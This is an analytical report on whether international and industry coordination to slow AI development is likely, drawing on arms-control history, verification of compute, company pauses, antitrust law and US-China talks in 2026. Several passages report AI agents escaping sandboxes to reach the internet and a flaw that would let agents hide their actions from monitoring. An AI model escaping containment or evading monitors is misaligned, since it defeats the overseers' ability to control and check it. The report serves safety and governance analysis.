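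The Baruch Plan failed even though only two countries really mattered to it, so a small group doesn't guarantee success. The United States, which was ahead, asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection and stop catching up in return for an American promise to give up nuclear weapons later. A freeze on AI training would put China in a similar position for as long as American developers led.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required less of the strongest states than of the others. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains that the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear technology, while the other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Argentina's diplomats called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". In AI, the nearest equivalent is a coalition that keeps advanced chips from outsiders while its members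 continue developing AI.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) looks good. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea withdrew in 50 years and that no country built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) takes the treaty's history as proof that agreements among many countries can make the world safer.

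But countries chose whether to join. Suppose 80 countries have little interest in the bomb and a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, while 20 more tempted countries have a 7 per cent chance. If the 80 join the treaty and the 20 stay out, members will be one-seventh as likely as non-members to start a programme, even if the treaty has no effect. This may be why researchers disagree about whether the treaty works. Of the 13 quantitative studies covered in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

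Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how likely each state was to ratify and comparing members with similar non-members. They put the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. If those were the chances of starting a programme and they stayed constant, about 11 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members would start one within ten years. Governments that want nuclear weapons have reason to hide it, so the comparison may still miss something. According to CSIS, anything it missed would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say by how much.

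The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Members of the convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

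The Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which damage the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its first version, agreed in 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to a full phase-out, and they have since eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-destroying substances.

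Circumstances favoured the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. In Barrett's model, coalitions stay small because countries benefit from staying out. The treaty removed much of that advantage by restricting members' trade in CFCs with non-members. Cheating could also be detected from measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

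| Agreement | Did states sign? | Did members mostly comply? | Did it avert harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | No agreement to comply with | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Not the Soviet Union | Unclear |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The success rate is 75 per cent if success means that an agreement was signed, 50 per cent if it means that the parties complied, and 25 per cent if it means that the agreement clearly averted harm. Averted harm is the hardest of these to judge, but it is the relevant measure for the shortfall because needed coordination is defined in terms of the risk of catastrophe.

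Signatories to an agreement need to be weighted by how much they matter to the problem. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, which models environmental treaties, scores membership by the members' share of world GDP, not their number. The Convention on Biological Diversity scores only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States is not a party. For AI, the share of advanced computing power would be a better weight.

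### Years of negotiation, or months after a disaster

The three treaties that entered into force took about 6 to 11 years to do so. Part of that time passes after negotiators agree on a text. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers 21 agreements outside intellectual property. Half of them took effect within 1.86 years of being agreed, though a few slow ones raise the average to 3.42 years.

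Governments have already written an AI treaty faster. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (GPPi, 2026) recounts that members of the Council of Europe and other states negotiated a convention on AI in about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but its negotiators made concessions to reach consensus, and its duties, which concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, require much less of states than a limit on training would.

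Whether a treaty would come in time depends on when AI becomes dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A treaty first proposed in October 2026 would take effect in 2032 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol and in 2038 at the pace of the NPT. Both dates are years after the earliest forecast, and only 2032 is before the latest.

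Governments can move much more quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that lasting international rules are more likely to follow a failure than to result from foresight. They recommend drafting treaties in advance so governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. Bennett's research, which included interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, supports this advice. Most arms control treaties were decades in the making, and diplomats had worked out definitions and inspection methods long before the politics allowed a deal.

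Governments agreed to the Chernobyl convention quickly, partly because it required little of them. They promised to share information, and none had to close a reactor. An AI crisis might also come too late for an agreement to help. MIRI's researchers argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of that system as well as further training.

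### What inspectors would have to detect

The Soviet biological programme shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, lists three things that can make a verified agreement viable: members can detect a significant violation, they do so in time, and they respond.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, aims to find out within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time as possible models for AI. One difference between nuclear and AI verification is timing. The table shows how long a cluster of H100 chips would need to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, based on the figures in MIRI's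 draft treaty.

| Chips in a secret cluster | Time to reach the ban | Chance of finding the site, by MIRI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | About 4 months | Can be quite difficult below this size |

A one-month standard would be useless against the larger clusters, which could finish training before anyone reacted. Inspectors would have to find these clusters before training started and then watch them continuously.

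*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to locate the computing power, confirm that known sites are not carrying out a large training run, and check that the results of safety tests are genuine. The first two tasks are very different, as nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 when they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme largely outside the sites it had opened to them.

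Even at a known site, it is hard to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, much as the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. MIRI's draft agreement would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Its researchers think methods for checking chips remotely are immature, and an owner could defeat some of them by not installing an update. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, since they may exist only in a researcher's notes. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them. The Soviet biological weapons programme was also exposed by insiders.

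The most ambitious study of how to verify compliance with international AI agreements is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). It starts from the premise that a government may refuse an agreement if it cannot tell whether others are complying, and it covers five families of possible agreements. An ideal system, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it, would prove that one side was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The study uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust, according to a summary of the same title from IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the study.

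*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. States could use the layers together, so that a state that evaded one might still be caught by another. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, and Baker thinks states cannot check compliance with confidence until the research has made significant progress.

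Secrecy may be a harder obstacle than engineering. In March 2026, before the American and Chinese governments announced talks on AI, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to its models and training methods. They also thought the United States had no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools could make commitments credible without exposing anyone's secrets. Such tools would address China's objection, but they would not give the United States a reason to constrain its industry.

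*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) calls verification essential, based on case studies of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. It says the Chemical Weapons Convention benefits from letting any member demand a surprise inspection of another. But no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, so any benefit came from deterrence, which is hard to measure. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that oversight or transparency made treaties more effective. Both findings can be true if inspection helps mainly when someone will act on the results.

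Countries would have to respond quickly to a violation of an AI agreement. MIRI's draft lets them keep their chips, so a government that openly broke the agreement could start training at once. If countries instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. MIRI's researchers chose the milder version because it preserves the use of existing AI.

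### How far the record applies to AI

The closest precedent would be an attempt by rival powers to give up a technology that both considered decisive, before either had fully developed it. The Baruch Plan comes close, since only one side had the bomb at the time, and it failed. With so few cases, a forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes, this rule gives the next attempt a 33 per cent chance of success after one failure and 20 per cent after three.

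The sample also favours famous cases. The Baruch Plan is a well-known failure, but most failed proposals have no name and are seldom counted, which makes success look more common than it was. Other famous cases would raise the success rate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the ballistic missile defences that both had started to build, and each used its own satellites to watch the other. The treaty took about five years from the first American proposal and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It shows that rivals can restrain a strategic technology when it depends on large installations that make cheating easy to see.

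Some past agreements succeeded where governments had little to give up. Bennett counts weapons that had lost much of their military value among arms control's successes, and complex technologies with both civilian and military uses among its mixed results. AI clearly belongs in the second group. The Montreal Protocol became much easier to keep once industry had substitutes for CFCs. MIRI's draft would leave a similar substitute by allowing AI built for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars. If such systems could provide most of what customers want, governments would give up less by banning general systems. But companies are investing in general systems because they expect them to do far more.

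States have also abandoned technologies without a treaty. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about $1 billion. Sweden gave up its plans for an atomic bomb during the 1960s, largely by its own decision, and then joined the NPT. Simply counting Sweden as a success for the treaty would therefore overstate the treaty's effect.

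In all three cases the government had concluded that it could manage without the weapon. Few governments think that about AI, though a developer that expected to lose control of its next system would have a similar reason to stop without an agreement. Restraint of this kind reduces the coordination needed, so forecasters who also included it in the coordination they expect would count it twice.

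## What developers and states have done, and what forecasters expect

A company may stop training because it fears its own model, which reduces the coordination needed, or because its rivals have agreed to stop too, which is coordination. The two pauses can look identical from outside, so anyone forecasting coordination from the events of 2026 has to ask what each actor gave up and whether its decision depended on what others did.

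An action that costs a developer money is better evidence that it would hold back under pressure than a public statement, which a developer with no intention of holding back can sign as easily as a sincere one. Suppose half of all developers would hold back, and 90 per cent of them sign a statement, as do 80 per cent of the others. A developer that signs is then 53 per cent likely to hold back, compared with 50 per cent for developers overall. Now suppose half of the developers that would hold back halt an expensive training run at some point, but only 5 per cent of the others do. A developer that has halted one is then 91 per cent likely to hold back.

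### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on competitive pressure. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By mid-September, nearly 1,400 people had signed (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, interview, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). Some signatories may have risked their standing at work, but their signatures did not bind their employers.

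On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies first admit outside evaluators and then coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments later extend the arrangement across borders. Three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

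Only the proposal to admit evaluators led quickly to pledges. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Evaluators inside a company can see how quickly and carefully it is developing AI, which would make a later agreement easier to check, but neither company promised to slow down.

The chief executives had also endorsed a slower pace without defining it. Leicht points out that the industry would have to choose what to limit, such as models' capabilities, the computing power used for research, or the share of a company's resources that goes to developing new models rather than running current ones. Three days after the essay appeared, he said he had seen little substantive response to Amodei's ideas from the other companies.

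Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. He compared AI to cars, saying that declining to sell faster cars until they are safe is different from giving up on building better ones. His argument works for dangers to the buyer but much less well for dangers to everyone, since a customer gains little by paying to protect strangers. Meta's absence matters for any slowdown because, as Leicht warns, a single major developer that defects could leave the world facing almost as much risk as before.

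### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

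These percentages depend partly on how much a company publishes, so they are not the chance that it keeps its word. A company that did everything it promised but published nothing would score badly. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers often had to decide what would count as keeping them. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and two years later outsiders still could not tell how much the companies had done.

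A second set of promises was easier to check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that about 18 months later, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

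Publishing a document is much easier than halting a model, so a 60 per cent success rate is poor, and the content of the documents makes the record worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers say may be natural in a young field. But they also found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its word.

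In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Judging by public scores that spring, no American company was several months ahead of all the others, so this condition would rarely have been met. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would be required to pause during a close race.

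A promise to pause if rivals pause too would be different, because it would be an offer to coordinate. A company would give up little by making this offer, since it would have to stop only after its rivals had agreed.

### Pauses that companies took alone

The costliest acts of 2026 were halts in the companies' own work.

| Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
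| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Doubts about the quality of the environments | After about a month |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model that gained limited internet access | On 1 October, after 11 days |

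*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August. The September pause was broader, as the company stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

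Each of these pauses was unilateral. The company stopped because of its own failure or doubt and resumed after making its own repairs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its halt conditional on a rival's or waited for a rival before resuming, so by the definition used here, they showed restraint without coordinating. The pauses were also short, since eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month follower lag.

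The pauses are still good evidence that the two companies will slow down somewhat after seeing a failure of their own. They are weaker evidence of how the companies would respond to a danger that nobody has yet seen, and they don't show whether either company would stop for longer than a repair takes, or while a rival was catching up.

Outsiders had little means of checking the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The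 review suggests that evaluators with good access can find problems a company has missed. To support an agreement between rivals, they would also have to confirm that the company had fixed those problems.

### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when the other chief executives publicly agreed with Amodei, though the plaintiffs say it began with the employees' statement in July. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".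 Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if the companies control its safety through private agreements.

The suit rests on the Sherman Act, the founding American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing benefits against harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

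Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the law already protects such an agreement under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can allow a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own legal problem by announcing a slowdown, when they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and slowed down as a side effect. The difference between legal and illegal cooperation can be small. In a European case quoted by Clubic, carmakers that had cooperated on cleaning exhaust gases then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

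| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Is it coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Little or none | No |
| Several do safety research together | Lower, with partial protection by statute | Yes, but shallow |
| Several adopt a safety protocol that delays some releases | Disputed | Yes |
| Several agree to develop AI more slowly | Highest | Yes, and deeper |

Even the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. The law therefore allows companies to hold back individually, but the legal risk grows as they coordinate more closely.

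The government could remove much of this risk. Amodei asked it to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration had dismissed the bid as "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The phrase refers to rules that protect established companies from newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

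Like the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) suspect the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the exemption request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. Their worry has a basis, because a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition, whatever their motives. But that does not reduce the danger of reckless development. An exemption could also be limited to named safety measures, with an official present at the talks and a published record.

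It is hard to tell how much antitrust law has held the companies back, because a company that would not have slowed down anyway can also cite it as a respectable reason. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is plausible for work with outside evaluators, because each company can admit them separately. Companies most need legal protection for a shared limit on the pace of development, and lawyers were still arguing about such a limit in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to several contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

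### A voluntary accord with deadlines

Instead of a waiver, the administration offered the companies a document to sign. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's preferred term for AI. It fits on one page. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

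- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and repairs them;
- an outside auditor that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump described it as "morally binding". It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or how capable their models become, which probably helps explain why Meta could sign it only weeks after declining to support a slowdown.

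Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has a schedule, which was set on 3 December when officials met the signatories. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

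None of these deadlines had arrived by 4 December, so the accord had produced no results that anyone could check. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, and each company will be able to see whether the others have done it. Even so, full compliance will be hard to achieve. If each of the six companies independently had a 90 per cent chance of meeting a deadline, the chance that all six would meet it would be 53 per cent. At the Seoul signatories' rate of 60 per cent, it would be 5 per cent, though the White House is watching the accord's signatories much more closely.

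Audits will not help much if nobody has decided what a company must prove. A company that writes its own standards and pays its own auditor can pass the audit and still take more risk than the public would accept. The government may add other kinds of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

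### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". *China Daily*, a state newspaper, pointed out that a safety framework without China would hardly be global. Amodei had also written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, which could have led a Chinese official to expect that China would lose by joining.

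The American and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to alert each other directly to serious AI incidents and to start what the Americans call a Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

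Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in time for that deadline. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

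BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The accounts from Bessent and Xinhua give that phrase little support. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue, where they could have compared test methods. The leaders met for an hour and also had trade and Iran to discuss.

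Either government would give up little at present by making the military pledge, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more kinds of military action, but neither government has described how to verify compliance. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company could build more capable systems at any speed without breaking it.

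The incident channel could do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a laboratory in China or the United States lost control of a model, an early warning might help companies in the other country contain it. Because both sides would gain from such warnings, the channel would be easier to maintain than a limit on training. A government might still hesitate to use it, because reporting a serious incident would also reveal how advanced its developers were and how poorly they protected their systems.

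Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" to manage but that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

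China favours cooperation, but on different terms. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, offering Shanghai as its headquarters. A year later Xi urged countries to take up open-source AI and promised to help developing nations build their own capabilities. He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These plans could bring in many countries that an American arrangement would leave out, and such a forum might later adopt safety rules. For now, their main purpose is to spread the technology. Spreading it without safety rules would increase the number of developers who have to be careful.

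### Duties that governments can enforce

Some developers have binding duties under the European Union's AI Act, though not under any agreement between the great powers. The Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

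In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

The European penalty can be far larger than California's. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, while a California penalty of $1 million would be roughly 0.005 per cent of turnover. A fine that small would hardly matter to a company that expected to gain billions by releasing a model a month early, although the bad publicity might matter more.

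These laws also depend on documents that the companies write. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds companies' own safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. If a framework is vague, a regulator will struggle to prove that the company broke it. Neither the European nor the state rules limit a model's capabilities or the speed of its development. They do coordinate developers by requiring a minimum of care from everyone they cover, but they don't reach a Chinese developer that stays out of those markets.

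### What analysts expect

Analysts writing in September 2026 mostly expected little from governments in the short run. Leicht thought a slowdown would need a standard for what counts as a slower pace, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to remove legal barriers, bind any defectors and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries. He noted that Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. The administration's treatment of the antitrust request in October supported his assessment.

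Singer, his co-author, was more hopeful about China. He thought Beijing had refused because of its rivalry with Washington, and might well change its position once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If Chinese developers trail the frontier by four to eight months, then between November 2026 and March 2027 they might build models comparable to those behind the July break-in. That could test his expectation fairly soon, although a Chinese company might keep a similar incident quiet.

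The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), written before the September summit, also said not to count the two leaders out. The two summits since then fit that view, but so would many other outcomes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early successes in farm trade could build trust. That is a reason to expect any agreements on AI to come late.

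Phrases such as "may well change" could mean a wide range of probabilities. One way to be more precise is to add China's participation as a fourth condition to Leicht's three, then give each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones have been met. The figures below are invented.

| Step, given the ones before it | Pessimist | Chance of getting this far | Optimist | Chance of getting this far |
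|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies agree on a standard | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| They accept a way to check it | 70% | 42% | 70% | 42% |
| The US government backs and enforces it | 25% | 11% | 60% | 25% |
| China joins | 30% | 3% | 50% | 13% |

The two forecasters agree completely about the companies, but one gives China four times the chance of eventually taking part that the other does. Each column of cumulative chances is also a forecast of how much coordination to expect. A real forecast would need a date and a precise definition for every row, since "backs" could mean anything from a waiver to a law with penalties.

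Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The accord's first deadline, for companies to hire their auditors, is 31 December. Whether the companies comply will give forecasters some evidence about the second row, but much less about the third and fourth, which depend on both governments accepting limits they rejected in September.

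## Methods for comparing the two estimates

To tell whether the coordination they expect is enough, forecasters have to combine their forecast with an estimate of how dangerous AI development would be at each level of coordination. A forecaster who gives China a 3 per cent chance of joining a slowdown may still think the world is fairly safe if they believe careful American developers would be enough, while another who gives China 13 per cent may expect disaster. AI researchers have combined the two estimates in two main ways, and climate policy offers a model for a third.

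### Adding up the risk across levels

The most direct method sorts possible futures into levels of coordination. The forecaster gives each level a probability and a risk of catastrophe, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

*Total risk = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₙRₙ*

Here *p₁* is the probability that coordination ends up at the first level, *R₁* is the risk of catastrophe at that level, and so on. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The figures in this table are invented.

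| Level of coordination | Probability | Risk at this level | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond today's | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Leading companies share safety standards | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| The United States and its allies bind their developers | 15% | 12% | 1.8 points |
| A verified agreement includes China | 5% | 5% | 0.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 30% |

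The same table gives the chance that coordination will fall short. Someone who tolerates a 25 per cent risk needs the second level of coordination, and there is a 50 per cent chance of not reaching it. Someone who tolerates only a 12 per cent risk needs the third level, and the chance of not reaching that is 80 per cent.

It also helps people decide where to put their effort. Moving ten points of probability from the lowest level to the next lowers the total risk by 1.5 points, while moving them to the highest level lowers it by 3.5. A campaign for the verified agreement is therefore better if it can move at least 4.3 points of probability for every ten that a campaign for shared standards could move.

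Safety research can also lower the risk within a level. A technique that cut the risk at the lowest level from 40 to 35 per cent would lower the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, more than moving ten points of probability up one level would. At the highest level, even removing all the remaining risk would lower the total by only a quarter of a point, because the world is so unlikely to reach that level.

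### Greenblatt's plans

The best-known set of levels comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, ranks futures by political will, or how hard governments and companies are prepared to try.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years and heavy investment |
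| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

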